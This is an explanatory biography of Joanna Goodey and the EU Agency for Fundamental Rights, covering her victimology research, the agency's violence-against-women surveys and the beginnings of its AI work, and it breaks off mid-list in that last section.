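# Joanna Goodey: from criminology to research on AI at the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights

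## Who is Joanna Goodey, and what does the Fundamental Rights Agency do?

Joanna Goodey, who publishes as Jo Goodey, is a criminologist and heads the Justice, Digital and Migration Unit at the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). FRA is an advisory body in Vienna. It collects data on how far people in the EU can rely on their rights in practice and uses the data to advise EU institutions and national governments. Goodey specialises in victims of crime, and her work at FRA has also included artificial intelligence since at least 2022.

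Goodey seems to have come to AI through management, without changing discipline. FRA does not list computing among her areas of expertise, which are victims of crime, hate crime, human trafficking and research methods, including surveys. The agency placed its AI projects in its Research and Data Unit. According to the conference biography *David Reichel*, Reichel managed them there after years of work with data and statistics on rights. Goodey was the agency's Head of Research, so AI fell within her remit when FRA began to research it.

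### Universities and the United Nations

Goodey studied criminology and human geography. According to FRA, she began teaching criminology and criminal justice in the mid-1990s as a lecturer in Sheffield's Law Faculty, and later became a lecturer at Leeds. During those years she also made regular study visits, as a fellow, to the Max Planck Institute for Foreign and International Criminal Law in Freiburg, Germany (now the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law).

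Goodey uses the title "Dr.", as do conference organisers who have introduced her. No available biography gives the university, subject or year of her doctorate, and FRA does not name the universities where she studied.

Before joining FRA, she spent two years as a research fellow at the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, which helps governments deal with drugs, organised crime and trafficking. She has also been a consultant to the International Narcotics Control Board, the expert body that monitors how states apply the UN drug treaties. FRA gives no dates for either role. Both UN bodies are based in Vienna, as is FRA. Her textbook, *Victims and Victimology*, came out in 2005.

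Her biographies also omit the year she joined the agency. FRA opened in March 2007, so any earlier start would have been at its predecessor, the European Monitoring Centre on Racism and Xenophobia. Some staff moved from the Monitoring Centre to FRA, including Andreas Accardo, now a fellow head of unit, who had joined the Centre in 2004. In 2009 Goodey published a chapter, *Immigrants as crime victims in the European Union*, which introduced a new FRA survey of immigrant groups. This indirect evidence is consistent with her working at the agency by then, but does not prove it.

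### Posts at the agency

Goodey's earliest dated post at FRA is Head of the Freedoms and Justice Department. She used that title on the opening slide of *Violence Against Women*, a December 2014 talk to Equinet, the network of Europe's national equality bodies. The talk was about the agency's survey of 42,000 women.

The Freedoms and Justice department was no longer among FRA's units when the agency reorganised on 16 November 2018. *New Structures at FRA* (Riehle, 2019) reports that the agency added one unit for institutional cooperation and another for technical assistance to three existing units: Research and Data, Communications and Events, and Corporate Services. FRA had presumably moved the department's research into Research and Data at some point in the preceding four years.

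By 2022 Goodey was Head of Research, according to the programme of the *International Conference on AI in Work, Innovation, Productivity and Skills*. The conference was run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Her title is probably shorthand for head of the Research and Data Unit, the only research unit in the 2018 structure. According to the OECD, she chaired the EU Agencies' Network on Scientific Advice in 2019, and in the same period she sat on the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the European Commission. The network brings together EU agencies whose job includes giving scientific advice, so as chair she worked with research managers from many fields, and the role had no special link to AI.

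FRA then reorganised again, though the exact date is uncertain. It was using the name "Justice, Digital and Migration Unit" by the 2024 Privacy Symposium, a data protection conference, where the name appears in the speaker biography *Ms Elise Lassus*. In 2025 the European Forum Alpbach still listed Siobhán McInerney-Lankford as head of the "Equality, Roma and Social Rights" unit, which FRA now calls Equality, Inclusion and Sustainability. As of September 2026, FRA had five units, none of them a separate research unit, and Goodey was Head of the Justice, Digital and Migration Unit.

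The unit's name matches three of the areas in FRA's 2026 work programme: justice, victims' rights and security; migration, asylum and borders; and data, AI and digitalisation. A smaller team within the unit, the Data and Digital sector, is responsible for AI. According to the speaker biography *Ann-Charlotte Nygard*, the sector also handles data protection, online content moderation, and the large EU databases for borders and security. Both Nygård and Reichel have held the title of sector head, so there is at least one layer of management between Goodey and the AI projects. Most FRA reports name no individual author, so her job title alone is not evidence that she wrote any of them.

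### How the EU came to have a rights agency

The EU began as an economic project and for decades had no body of its own for fundamental rights. The Monitoring Centre on Racism and Xenophobia, which opened in Vienna in 1997, covered one part of the field. Tamás Molnár's *The European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights* (2026) describes in detail what happened next. Molnár writes in a personal capacity, but the agency he sometimes praises employs him as a senior legal researcher.

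In December 2003 the member states announced, rather surprisingly in Molnár's view, that they wanted a human rights agency. The EU treaties did not provide for one, so the governments relied on the "flexibility clause", which lets the EU legislate in areas the treaties do not expressly cover, provided every member state agrees. Resistance came mainly from the Council of Europe, a separate and older organisation of 46 states with its own human rights treaty and a court in Strasbourg. It feared that the new agency would duplicate its work. Negotiations took more than two years and changed the European Commission's original proposal considerably. The Council of the EU, where the national governments sit, adopted Regulation 168/2007 in February 2007, and FRA replaced the Monitoring Centre on 1 March. Its first director took office only in June 2008.

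FRA assesses law and practice against the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union, or EU Charter. This is the EU's own list of rights, including privacy, the protection of personal data, freedom of expression, non-discrimination and the right to an effective remedy before a court. The Charter has had the same legal force as the EU treaties since the Treaty of Lisbon took effect on 1 December 2009. It binds the EU's institutions in everything they do, but member states only when they are implementing EU law. A national measure with no connection to EU law falls outside the Charter, but it may still breach the national constitution or the European Convention on Human Rights, a Council of Europe treaty.

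Many Charter rights have a counterpart in the Convention, and Article 52 of the Charter says the two should be interpreted consistently. They have still diverged somewhat. Pollicino and Monti (2026), in *The Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA) and the EU's Digital Regulation*, observe that the Charter is becoming more autonomous, with the Convention often serving only as a minimum standard. FRA's interpretation of the Charter is expert opinion, since the Court of Justice of the European Union has final authority over its meaning.

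### Law combined with surveys

Lawyers at human rights bodies have traditionally compared statutes and judgments with the relevant treaty and written up the gaps. FRA does this too, with help from a network called FRANET, which has a contractor in every member state. On request, each contractor supplies information on the law and the situation in its country, and FRA's staff use it to compare the countries.

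FRA contributes social science by surveying and interviewing people about what has happened to them. The *Consolidated Annual Activity Report of the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights* (2023) highlights its work with hard-to-reach groups. A committee of 11 independent scientists advises on method and must be involved as early as possible when a study is being prepared. FRA usually publishes the results as a comparative report with recommendations.

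In a 2014 presentation to the equality bodies, Goodey argued for this approach. She said that one can judge whether a law on violence works by evidence of whether women report abuse and whether they are satisfied with the services they then receive, neither of which can be learned from reading the law. One example in her slides was that half of the women in the survey either said their country had no specific law on domestic violence or did not know whether it had one.

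Molnár regards this mixture of legal and statistical work as the agency's most innovative feature. His examples are the violence against women survey, a later survey of the general population's experience of fundamental rights, and a 2022 report on bias in algorithms. FRA treats algorithms as another setting in which people may be denied their rights, and tries to gather evidence about it.

### The 2022 change to the mandate

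For its first fifteen years FRA worked within a five-year list of topics, the Multiannual Framework, which the Council of the EU adopted. The agency's powers in policing and criminal justice were also uncertain, because in 2007 these matters belonged to a separate "pillar" of the EU with its own rules. The Treaty of Lisbon abolished the pillars, and most scholars concluded that this automatically extended FRA's remit. The agency was cautious and, according to Molnár, carried out such work only when an EU institution, usually the European Parliament, expressly asked for it.

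Regulation 2022/555, which the Council adopted in April 2022, resolved the doubts about FRA's remit by expressly including police cooperation and judicial cooperation in criminal matters. It also replaced the Multiannual Framework with a programming document that the agency adopts every year after consulting the Commission and its own scientific committee. FRA had already worked on some subjects related to crime, including victims' rights and access to justice. But policing and criminal courts are Goodey's field as a criminologist, and the use of AI there can seriously harm people's rights. After 2022 the agency could plan research in these areas without waiting for a request.

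### What FRA cannot do

FRA does not handle individual complaints, so it cannot provide a remedy to someone whose rights have been violated. It also cannot fine anyone or order a government to act. It may not rule on whether a member state has broken EU law or whether an existing EU law is valid. The Commission pursues breaches by member states, and the Court of Justice decides both questions. FRA does not usually issue reports about a single country, but its comparative reports do describe failings in named member states.

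Once the Commission has proposed a bill, including one on AI, FRA may give a formal legal opinion on it only if an EU institution asks. According to Molnár, the Parliament asks most often, the Commission seldom, and the Council of the EU has never asked. The 2022 reform kept this rule. FRA has recently begun commenting earlier, in "legal position papers" on ideas that have not yet become bills. It has published two, one on centres outside the EU for people facing deportation and one on states that use migrants to exert political pressure.

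FRA's work is also limited to the 27 member states and three candidate countries with observer status (Albania, North Macedonia and Serbia). It cannot examine the EU's foreign and security policy. With about 110 staff and a budget of roughly €26.6 million in 2025, it is among the less well-resourced of the EU's justice and home affairs agencies.

Scholars differ on how much influence FRA has as an adviser. Olivier De Schutter, a legal scholar whom Molnár cites, worries that a mainly advisory mandate turns political conflicts over rights into technical questions. Pollicino and Monti see more power in the role. They argue that nobody can organise case law without interpreting it, so when FRA tells legislators what a right requires, it helps to settle how the EU understands that right. They looked for this influence in official documents and verbatim records but did no interviews, so their findings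 would not capture advice given in private meetings.

FRA's work has moved somewhat beyond advice. Between 2016 and 2025 it kept staff at the migration reception centres on the Greek islands in the Aegean, and it sends observers on inspections of how countries apply the rules of the Schengen area, the zone without internal border checks. The Commission must complete its next evaluation of the agency by the end of April 2027. One current proposal would let FRA give opinions on draft EU laws without an invitation. A more ambitious one would turn it into an authority that handles complaints and can bring cases before the Court of Justice.

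## What did Goodey study as a criminologist, and what is "Victims and Victimology" about?

Most of what Goodey published up to 2008 belongs to victimology, the study of crime victims, the harm they suffer, and how the law and services treat them. She first studied children's fear of crime, then the place of victims in the courts and women trafficked into the EU. During this period she also wrote a textbook on the field.

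### Fear of crime in boys and girls

Victim surveys did much to make fear of crime a research subject. Researchers ask a sample of the public what crimes they have experienced, whether or not they told the police. The answers show how much crime goes unreported. Researchers can also ask about things police records leave out, such as how worried people are or how a burglary affected a household. The first national British Crime Survey, in 1982, included questions on fear and on the effects of crime, as Bottomley noted in *Review Article: Victims of Crime* (1988).

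In the early survey results, young working-class men, especially those who went to pubs and clubs, were the most likely to be attacked, but women and older people said they were the most anxious. Some concluded that fears so out of proportion to the risk must be irrational. Trickett (2007), in *Masculinities and the 'fear of crime'*, instead blames the surveys for leaving out people's experience and circumstances.

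Ten years earlier, Goodey had written about the men who said they were not afraid. In *Boys Don't Cry* (*British Journal of Criminology*, 1997), she rejected the stereotype of the fearless male and the fearful female. She argued that children learn what fear is supposed to mean for a boy or a girl, and that these meanings become "fixed" during childhood and adolescence. She explained this using hegemonic masculinity, the version of manhood that a society ranks above the others and uses to judge men. Boys benefit from appearing fearless, but the role leaves them unable to talk about their feelings. Goodey thought that class and race shaped the role too, and she called racism "one of the ugliest expressions of exaggerated masculinity".

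The evidence seems to have come from a nine-month study she carried out in 1991–92 at a state school in northern England. A total of 663 pupils aged 11 to 16 filled in a questionnaire modelled on a victim survey. It covered their own experiences of crime, what they knew of other people's experiences on and around the local housing estate, and the influence of friends, parents, school and the media. Overall, girls reported more fear than boys. Fear seemed to decline somewhat with age, but the difference between the sexes remained. Goodey argued that girls learn this greater fear, and that puberty is the turning point, when girls come to see themselves as possible targets of sexual violence and boys as the threat.

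This is good evidence of a gap between the sexes, but weaker evidence of how the gap arises. Nine months was too short to follow children from 11 to 16, so the claim that meanings become fixed in adolescence depends on comparing younger pupils with older ones. Because the pupils were all white and working class, Goodey could not compare classes or ethnic groups within the school, and what she wrote about class and race must have rested more on theory or on other people's research.

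Later researchers mostly built on the article. Trickett (2009) interviewed 45 men in a suburb of Birmingham for *'Don't Look Now'* and took her age groups (16–21, 25–45 and over 60) partly from the life stages that Goodey had highlighted. Many of the men talked about fearing for someone else. A 37-year-old father, whose house had been burgled while he and his wife slept, said it had frightened him for weeks, then added that the fear was really for his wife. Trickett suggests that men can voice their own anxiety this way and still look fearless, which supports Goodey's suspicion of what men say about themselves. But nine of the 15 men aged 25–45 also felt especially vulnerable when out with a partner or children. Fatherhood had changed what they feared, which counts somewhat against the idea that men's fears are settled in adolescence.

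Kinsella, in *Femininity, Masculinity and Fear of Crime within Heterosexual Relationships*, interviewed four disc jockeys and karaoke hosts on Merseyside. All four feared for somebody close to them, and one wondered if he had once used such worry to control a girlfriend. Four men who knew each other through work cannot represent men in general. Trickett's thesis is a more serious challenge, because Trickett doubts that anyone can measure fear at all. If that is right, Goodey's questionnaire has the same weakness as the national surveys. In 2009 Trickett wrote that researchers had still made little effort to explain why men report less fear.

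### Victims' rights and defendants' rights

Goodey next worked on what happens to victims after a crime reaches court. In an English criminal trial, the state prosecutes the defendant, and the victim appears, if at all, as a witness. In *Integrating a Victim Perspective within Criminal Justice* (2000), Goodey and Adam Crawford, a colleague at Leeds, brought together criminologists, lawyers and others to consider the effects of giving victims a larger role. Crawford wrote the introduction and the closing chapter, and Goodey wrote an overview of the key themes.

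Some of what victims want does not disadvantage the defendant. Examples are information about the progress of the case and help from a support service. Giving victims influence over decisions such as the sentence or the date of release is more difficult, because a court owes the defendant a judgment on the evidence and the law. The collection included writers with different concerns about this. Edna Erez wrote about bringing victims into the process through victim impact statements, in which they describe to the sentencing court how the crime affected them. Andrew Ashworth, a law professor, contributed a chapter on victims' rights, defendants' rights and criminal procedure.

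In a separate short comment, Ashworth asked whether a victim's forgiveness or desire for revenge should influence a court. He suggested that it would be fairest to sentence people for the harm they intended or knowingly risked, regardless of the harm that followed or what the victim thinks. If two men threw the same punch and only one of their victims fell and fractured his skull, both men would receive the same sentence, because the difference between them is luck. Victims would keep their right to compensation.

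Supporters of impact statements reply that a judge cannot weigh harm without knowing about it, and that hearing from the victim does not take away any of the defendant's rights. Some research has found that the statements have little effect on the severity of sentences. That should reassure defendants, but it also means victims have less influence than they may have expected.

England and Wales introduced the Victim Personal Statement in 2001, a year after the collection appeared, to fulfil a commitment the government had made in 1996. Rock (2024), in *Victim Personal Statements*, describes such statements as a key element of sentencing but reports continuing problems in practice. As of February 2024, the right to make a statement came from a code for victims, and Parliament had not yet put it into statute.

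Reviewers seem to have liked Crawford and Goodey's collection, though the evidence is a few quotations that the publisher chose. A reviewer in *Criminal Justice* called it "a telling portrait of thinking about victimization at the end of the century", and one in *The Law Teacher* recommended it for university law libraries and graduate students.

### Trafficked women and uncertain numbers

By 2003 Goodey was at the United Nations in Vienna and writing about sex trafficking. In *Migration, Crime and Victimhood* (2003) she objected to the way Europeans discussed migration and crime. Governments worried about unwanted immigrants and national security, and criminologists concentrated on transnational criminals. She looked instead at what happened to the migrants, using the case of poor women from central and eastern Europe whom traffickers brought into the EU's sex industry after the communist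 governments fell. She concluded that most migrants, like most EU citizens, are victims of crime first and perpetrators second.

Goodey proposed a response to sex trafficking that combined prevention, prosecution and protection. These aims can conflict. Prosecutors need women to testify against traffickers, but women who testify may need protection from retaliation. In *Sex trafficking in women from central and east european countries* (2004), she examined the tension between treating these women as victims and using them as informants. If the authorities help only those who give evidence, a woman too frightened to testify gets no help, although she may need it most.

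Goodey was also sceptical of the "good practice" that international bodies were recommending. In *Promoting 'Good Practice' in Sex Trafficking Cases* (2004), she criticised proposals that ignored what a country already offers crime victims in general. Legal systems give victims very different roles, so a measure that works in one country may rely on a role that victims don't have in another. An earlier chapter, *Recognising Organised Crime's Victims* (2003), pointed out the limits of witness protection and of criminal justice reform generally, and called for more emphasis on prevention.

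These publications are mainly critiques of policy. Goodey used some of her own research on practice in selected member states, but she was writing about the whole EU and said her account in the 2004 article was necessarily generic. Other scholars have questioned the vocabulary of the entire debate. *Problematizing Trafficking for the Sex Sector* criticises accounts that divide everyone into male criminals and innocent young women. Another objection is that focusing on "sex slaves" hides migration policy's role in trafficking and lets states limit what they owe to other exploited workers. Goodey's argument is partly open to this objection, since she wanted these women to be recognised as victims. But she often put "victims" in quotation marks, and she treated the women's abuse as a human rights matter as well as a crime.

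By then at FRA, Goodey (2008) set out in *Human trafficking* what researchers knew and did not know about the scale and nature of trafficking in its various forms, and asked if policy had any firm basis. She wrote that the data were often "at best, sketchy". This is because traffickers hide what they do, many victims avoid the authorities, and ordinary household surveys hardly ever reach them.

Goodey used the word "industry" for both the criminal business of trafficking and the intergovernmental and non-governmental organisations that had grown up to identify, map and fight it. The remark was pointed, since she had worked for the UN and now worked for an EU agency. It also reflects on her own 2003 article, which treated the growth of trafficking from central and eastern Europe as established, although such poor data make it difficult to say how large the growth was.

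### The textbook

Longman published Goodey's *Victims and Victimology* in October 2004 with a 2005 copyright date, so both years appear in references to it. The book has eight chapters and is meant for undergraduates and postgraduates. Most of it concerns England and Wales, with examples from elsewhere. According to the back cover, Goodey was already a research administrator at the Monitoring Centre, FRA's predecessor.

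Goodey begins her case for the book by observing that few people experience crime as criminals, while far more experience it as victims or as a general unease that makes life worse. Yet she argued that academics and policymakers had given most of their attention to offenders, and that victimology had never had the standing of the rest of criminology. She set out to explain this neglect and the surge of interest that had recently followed.

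The surge was visible around the turn of the century, when the Home Office, the British interior ministry, had a Procedures and Victims Unit and committees on victims had multiplied across the criminal justice agencies. The academic neglect had eased by 2020. Davies and Cook (2020) report that many criminology degrees now include a module on victimology, although research on witnesses remains patchy. Victims and offenders are less distinct than Goodey's starting point suggests, because many people are both. Her collection with Crawford had included a chapter by David Miers on victims who take the law into their own hands and become offenders.

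The first chapter places victims and victimology in context. Historians disagree about who coined the word "victimology". Some credit Benjamin Mendelsohn, a lawyer who surveyed his own clients, with using it in 1947, and others name Fredric Wertham, an American psychiatrist who called for such a science in 1949. Mendelsohn wanted the field to include people harmed by accidents and natural disasters. Hans von Hentig, another founder, treated a crime as a relationship between offender and victim. This view led to the influential ideas that some people are especially prone to victimisation and that victims sometimes help bring the crime about.

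This can easily lead to blaming the victim. Oxford University Press's *Chapter 22 Chapter Synopses*, a guide to a criminology textbook, describes the approaches of the 1940s as "somewhat unhelpful" and emphasises how feminism and other social movements later changed how people think about victims. People still sympathise with some victims more than others. Kinsella cites Goodey's book as a source on how expectations of proper feminine behaviour affect which women count as deserving victims.

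Chapters 2 and 3 deal with counting victims and with fear of crime and vulnerability, the subjects of Goodey's school research. Kinsella cites Goodey for the view that victim surveys are the only viable way to estimate how widespread fear is and how it affects people, and on the common argument that fear is unfounded when it has no basis in the statistics. Survey results depend heavily on how the interviewer words the question. In 2003–04, just before the book came out, researchers added questions to the British Crime Survey about how often people had felt worried and how strongly. *Reassessing the fear of crime* reports that few people felt worried often, and that the older questions exaggerated everyday worry. The surveys may therefore have overstated the problem for two decades, even though they may be indispensable.

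The fourth chapter is about the relationship between academic victimology and victim advocacy, which the publisher describes as "interplay and conflict". Advocates need a clear case for better services, but researchers may find that a service does not help or that a campaign's numbers are too high, as Goodey's later article on trafficking data illustrates.

Chapter 5 covers victims' needs and rights, and chapter 6 covers balancing their rights with those of offenders. Goodey assesses victims both as consumers of services and as citizens with rights. Rights let victims do more than complain about a poor service, because they can insist on a right even when the authorities find it inconvenient. Compensation, one of the book's case studies, is among the easier rights to defend because no defendant loses anything when the state pays a victim of violence whose offender is penniless or unknown.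 Goodey had argued for state payments across the EU in a chapter of her own. The book also covers the probation service's work with victims, and repeat victimisation, in which the same person or household suffers crime repeatedly.

In chapter 7, Goodey asks whether restorative justice is a "victim-centred paradigm shift". In restorative justice, the victim and the offender, often with relatives or neighbours, meet to discuss the harm and decide how to repair it. Crawford and Goodey's collection had already examined one version, the family group conferences of New Zealand. It was reasonable for Goodey to phrase the chapter title as a question. *Embodied victims*, a study of how the idea developed, notes that early restorative practices focused more on the needs of offenders, many of them young, and that victims became central later. Sceptics doubt that a meeting can really be for the victim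 when its main purpose is to change the offender's behaviour, though a victim who wants an apology or money may still benefit.

The last chapter covers victims whom researchers had neglected or only begun to notice. Goodey's main examples are white-collar crime and trafficking in women for sexual exploitation. White-collar crime is hard to study with a victim survey because customers may never learn that a company has cheated them out of a small sum, and so cannot tell an interviewer about it.

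## What did Goodey work on at the agency before AI?

Goodey's best-documented work at FRA before she turned to AI was on violence against women. On 5 March 2014 the agency published the first survey to cover the subject in every EU country. Goodey, who headed the Freedoms and Justice Department, presented the results at conferences and later wrote a journal article about them. FRA's staff designed the questionnaire and analysed the answers, but the agency's main report credits them only as a group, so her share of that work is unknown.

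The survey left out trafficking, which Goodey had written about for years. In Prospect's *Violence against women is Europe's secret shame*, she said that EU politicians were focusing on trafficking, forced marriage and female genital mutilation. She added that if the survey's figures had come from another part of the world, people would expect EU leaders to call them unacceptable.

### Interviews with 42,000 women

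The European Parliament asked FRA for comparable data on violence against women in 2009, and the national governments repeated the request in 2010. Many countries already had their own surveys, but these used different questions, age groups and methods. Their estimates of the share of women who had experienced physical or sexual violence in their lives ranged from 9.6% to 67.8%.

FRA spent two years developing a single questionnaire and tested a draft in six countries. A consortium that included the polling company Ipsos MORI then interviewed 42,000 women aged 18 to 74 between March and September 2012, about 1,500 in each of the 28 member states except Luxembourg, where it interviewed about 900. It chose the women at random, from registers or address lists where it could get them. Elsewhere, interviewers found households by walking a random route, a method FRA had also used in EU-MIDIS, its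 survey of minorities. They could not interview a mother in place of the daughter selected, and they made at least three return visits before giving up on an address.

All the interviewers were women with special training, and they spoke to each respondent alone, usually at her home, for between 25 minutes and more than two hours. They did not tell the rest of the household what the survey was about, because a violent partner might be listening. FRA explains that they also avoided words such as "rape" and "abuse" because women might understand them in different ways. Instead, they asked if anyone had slapped, kicked or burned the woman, or held her down to force her into sex.

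The sample excluded women in institutions and those who spoke none of the official languages of the country they lived in. This would have left out some of the migrants Goodey had written about. FRA did not ask about trafficking or genital mutilation because a general sample would have included too few victims.

### How definitions change the results

One in three women (33%) had experienced physical or sexual violence since the age of 15, and 8% had experienced it in the previous 12 months. Among women who had ever had a partner, 22% had experienced violence from one. The 33% covers acts ranging from shoving to stabbing, but excluding pushing and shoving lowers the figure for physical violence only from 31% to 25%, because most women who reported a shove also reported other acts.

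The figures for sexual harassment depend more on the definition. In her December 2014 talk to the equality bodies, Goodey gave figures from the same interviews for two lists of acts. On the list of 11 acts, 55% of women had experienced harassment since the age of 15, compared with 45% on a shorter list of six of those acts. The shorter list has unwelcome touching, offensive sexual comments or jokes, indecent exposure, and three acts involving explicit pictures, messages or pornography. The longer one adds intrusive questions, remarks about appearance, unsuitable invitations and online advances, and intimidating staring or leering, which was the most common of the 11.

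The choice of list matters even more for the previous 12 months, where using the shorter list lowers the rate from 21% to 13%. Over a lifetime, a woman who has been leered at has probably also experienced something on the shorter list, but this is less likely within a single year. Comparing two harassment surveys therefore means little unless they counted the same acts.

### How much goes unreported

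In *FRA's Violence Against Women Survey*, presented at a conference in Prague in May 2015, Goodey said that police statistics measure what people are willing to report and what the police are willing and able to record. FRA's survey shows how much such statistics miss. Among women who had been sexually harassed, 35% had told no one about the most serious incident, 28% had told a friend and 24% a relative. Only 4% had told their employer, and 4% the police.

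Because not all harassment is a crime, the figures for physical and sexual violence are a better guide than the 4% to how often women report offences. About 14% of women who had experienced violence from a partner reported the most serious incident to the police, as did 13% of those who had experienced it from someone else. The rate for all incidents is probably lower, since women are presumably less likely to report the less serious ones. A few weeks before the launch, FRA announced in *Unreported violence against women masks true extent of problem* that two-thirds of victims had contacted neither the police nor any other service.

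Women who did not go to the police gave different reasons depending on the kind of violence. After physical violence by a partner, 41% had dealt with it themselves or regarded it as a family matter, and 34% thought it too minor or had never considered reporting it. After sexual violence by a partner, 23% mentioned shame and 20% fear of the offender. Women who did go to the police were less satisfied with them than with doctors or hospitals.

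This makes police figures a poor basis for comparing countries. Between 2005 and 2007, police recorded 47 rapes a year per 100,000 people in Sweden and two in Greece and Hungary. FRA suggested that a high figure may mean women trust the police enough to report rape.

Surveys also miss some violence. Only 17% of women aged 60 or over reported violence by someone other than a partner since the age of 15, compared with 26% of those under 30, even though the older women had more years to report on. Some of them had probably forgotten incidents from decades earlier, or no longer thought them worth mentioning.

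### Goodey's case for using the data

Goodey set out her own view in *Violence Against Women*, an article about the survey for a special issue of the *Journal of Interpersonal Violence*. She argued that the EU had lacked the comparable data it needed to make policy on violence against women, and that the survey could now support a renewed response. She concentrated on women who do not report violence, to show how such data can be useful in practice. She avoided the usual academic format and left the detailed analysis to the other contributors.

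In her Prague talk, Goodey gave examples of the policies she had in mind. Few victims contact specialist support services, so services that wait for women to come forward will miss most of them. Health services see more victims than the police do, and 87% of women thought it acceptable for doctors to ask about violence. Goodey therefore wanted doctors to know how to respond, and she wanted clearer rules on medical confidentiality. She was more cautious about placing victim support in police stations, and wanted countries to review whether this served victims in practice.

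The data show where women go for help, but not whether more women would disclose violence if doctors asked, or whether they would be safer afterwards. Finding out would require a trial, or at least a comparison of places with different policies.

Goodey also urged countries to run their own surveys regularly and to record in official data the sex of victims and perpetrators and the relationship between them. She cited FRA's working group with member states on measuring hate crime as a precedent. She had already written about crime against minorities, including a 2009 chapter on immigrants as victims.

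### Why were the Nordic figures so high?

The highest rates of violence since the age of 15 were in Denmark (52%), Finland (47%) and Sweden (46%), all known for equality between the sexes. Researchers call this the "Nordic paradox". The lowest rates were in Poland (19%), Austria (20%) and Croatia (21%). Across the EU, rates tended to be higher in countries that scored higher on the Gender Equality Index of the European Institute for Gender Equality (EIGE), another EU agency. The correlation was 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match.

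The dispute is about whether Nordic women experience more violence or are more willing to talk about it. FRA tentatively offered five explanations. Two concern disclosure, since people in some countries find it more acceptable to discuss violence, and greater equality may encourage women to speak up. The other three concern the violence itself. Women who work and go out more may face more risk, and countries differ in their drinking habits and in violent crime generally.

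FRA also compared its figures with those of national surveys. A Danish telephone survey had found that 50% of women had experienced violence or threats, against 55% in FRA's data on a similar definition. In Italy, the national figure was 32% and FRA's was 29%. FRA's method is therefore unlikely to have created the pattern, but women's openness about violence could still differ between countries, which would affect national surveys too.

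FRA had also tested for reluctance to talk. After the interview, each woman could answer six questions on paper and seal them in an envelope that the interviewer would not open. Including these answers raised the rate of physical violence by partners from 20% to 24%. If women in low-rate countries were hiding more from interviewers, the envelopes should have added more there, but they added just as little in Austria and Spain as in Denmark. Hungary was the exception, where the rate rose from 19% to 33%. The test is weak evidence against the disclosure explanation because a woman who hides violence from an interviewer may not want to write it down either. The paper form also asked about "violence" without listing acts, so the two sets of answers are not strictly comparable.

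Injuries showed the opposite pattern. In Austria and Poland, more than 60% of the worst incidents of partner violence caused an injury, compared with 42% in Denmark. FRA suggested that women in countries with low rates may have mentioned only fairly serious violence. Violence there may also be rarer but more severe.

The Nordic countries no longer have the highest rates when only partner violence in the previous 12 months is counted. The rate was 4% in Denmark and 5% in Finland and Sweden, compared with 6% in Bulgaria, Greece, Hungary, Italy and Romania, though differences of a point or two mean little in samples of this size. Denmark and Sweden were still among the highest for recent violence by anyone (11%), so much of the recent difference comes from people other than partners. That fits the idea that going out and working expose women to more risk.

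LSE's *Take a map of Europe* makes a similar argument about education. It says that a woman's risk of sexual violence from a stranger rises with her education, and that such violence punishes women who break with traditional roles. FRA's broader figures for physical and sexual violence by non-partners also rise, from 19% of women with primary education to 27% of graduates. Graduates may be more willing to report violence, but that cannot easily explain the rise by itself, because they reported slightly less partner violence than other women. Still, the figures do not show why the attackers acted, and graduates may spend more time in places where such violence happens.

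### The second EU survey

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, began developing a new survey in 2016. National statistical offices carried it out in 18 countries, and Italy supplied data from its own surveys. Eight countries, including Germany and Sweden, chose not to take part, so FRA and EIGE collected the data there. The survey includes 114,023 interviews conducted between September 2020 and March 2024.

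According to FRA and EIGE's *EU Gender-based Violence Survey* (2026), 30.7% of women had experienced physical violence, threats or sexual violence in adulthood. Van Campenhout (2026), in *One in three EU women face violence, most cases unreported, survey finds*, reported this as a slight decrease from 33%, but FRA and EIGE describe the rates as largely the same. Their caution seems right, because the new figure includes threats, which the old one did not, and the United Kingdom has left the EU.

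The national results changed much more than the average:

| Country | Violence since age 15, 2012 survey | Violence since age 15, later survey |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | 47% | 57.1% |
| Sweden | 46% | 52.5% |
| Hungary | 28% | 49.1% |
| Denmark | 52% | 47.5% |
| Germany | 35% | 25.6% |
| Poland | 19% | 16.7% |
| Bulgaria | 28% | 11.9% |

Differences in method, or in what women were willing to disclose, must explain much of the change in Hungary and Bulgaria. The rates count violence since the age of 15, and most women in the later age range were already adults in 2012, so past violence should still count and real changes could hardly produce such large swings. Hungary's rise also fits the answers women gave in sealed envelopes in 2012, which suggested that many there were not telling interviewers everything.

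The Nordic paradox persists, but FRA and EIGE now find two groups of countries. Among countries with high equality scores, women disclose more sexual violence where equality is greater (a correlation of 0.46), while among those with low scores the relationship is weakly negative (−0.25). FRA and EIGE take this as evidence that equality affects willingness to disclose. But with only 27 countries split into two groups, correlations of this size are not strong evidence, and they cannot distinguish differences in disclosure from differences in actual violence.

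Differing definitions again explain some apparent changes. In 2012, 5% of women said that someone had forced them into sex by holding them down or hurting them. The new figure for rape is 9.2%, but it also includes women who were unable to refuse or gave in to coercion. The figure for rape with force or threats is 4.8%, almost the same as in 2012. The new EU-wide figure for harassment, 30.8%, covers only incidents at work. When FRA and EIGE asked about all settings in their eight countries, the figure was 54.3%.

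Most violence still goes unreported. FRA's *EU-wide survey highlights scale of psychological, economic, and cyber violence against women* puts the share of women who reported partner violence to the police at 6.1%, but the full report shows that this applies only to current partners. The share was 16.8% for previous partners and 11.3% for non-partners. A woman may find it safer to go to the police once a relationship is over. These figures cover the most recent incident, while the 2012 figures cover the most serious one, so comparing them does not show whether reporting has improved. Eurostat plans to repeat the survey in all member states in 2027–28, which should allow a fairer comparison.

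## How did AI enter the agency's research, and what was Goodey's part?

FRA began working on AI in 2017. Goodey was involved by December 2018, when she was listed as a member of the European Commission's expert group on AI.

### From big data to AI

FRA first approached AI through "big data", the very large datasets from which software learns to make predictions about people. The agency explains on its project page *Artificial intelligence, big data and fundamental rights* that the growing use of such software threatened privacy, data protection and equality. Public authorities and businesses needed clear guidance on how to respect these rights, and the EU institutions were already drafting policy. In *AI vs fundamental rights*, a presentation given after the EU passed its AI law, Reichel adds that the debate had been generic and abstract, and based on little evidence.

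In February 2018 FRA held a meeting of experts from universities, business, campaign groups and government. Three short papers followed:

- The first, in May 2018, dealt with discrimination by algorithms. Software can disadvantage an ethnic group without having any data on ethnicity, because something else, such as a postcode, may stand in for it.
- The second, in June 2019, was about data quality, and how errors and gaps in the data can lead to unfair decisions.
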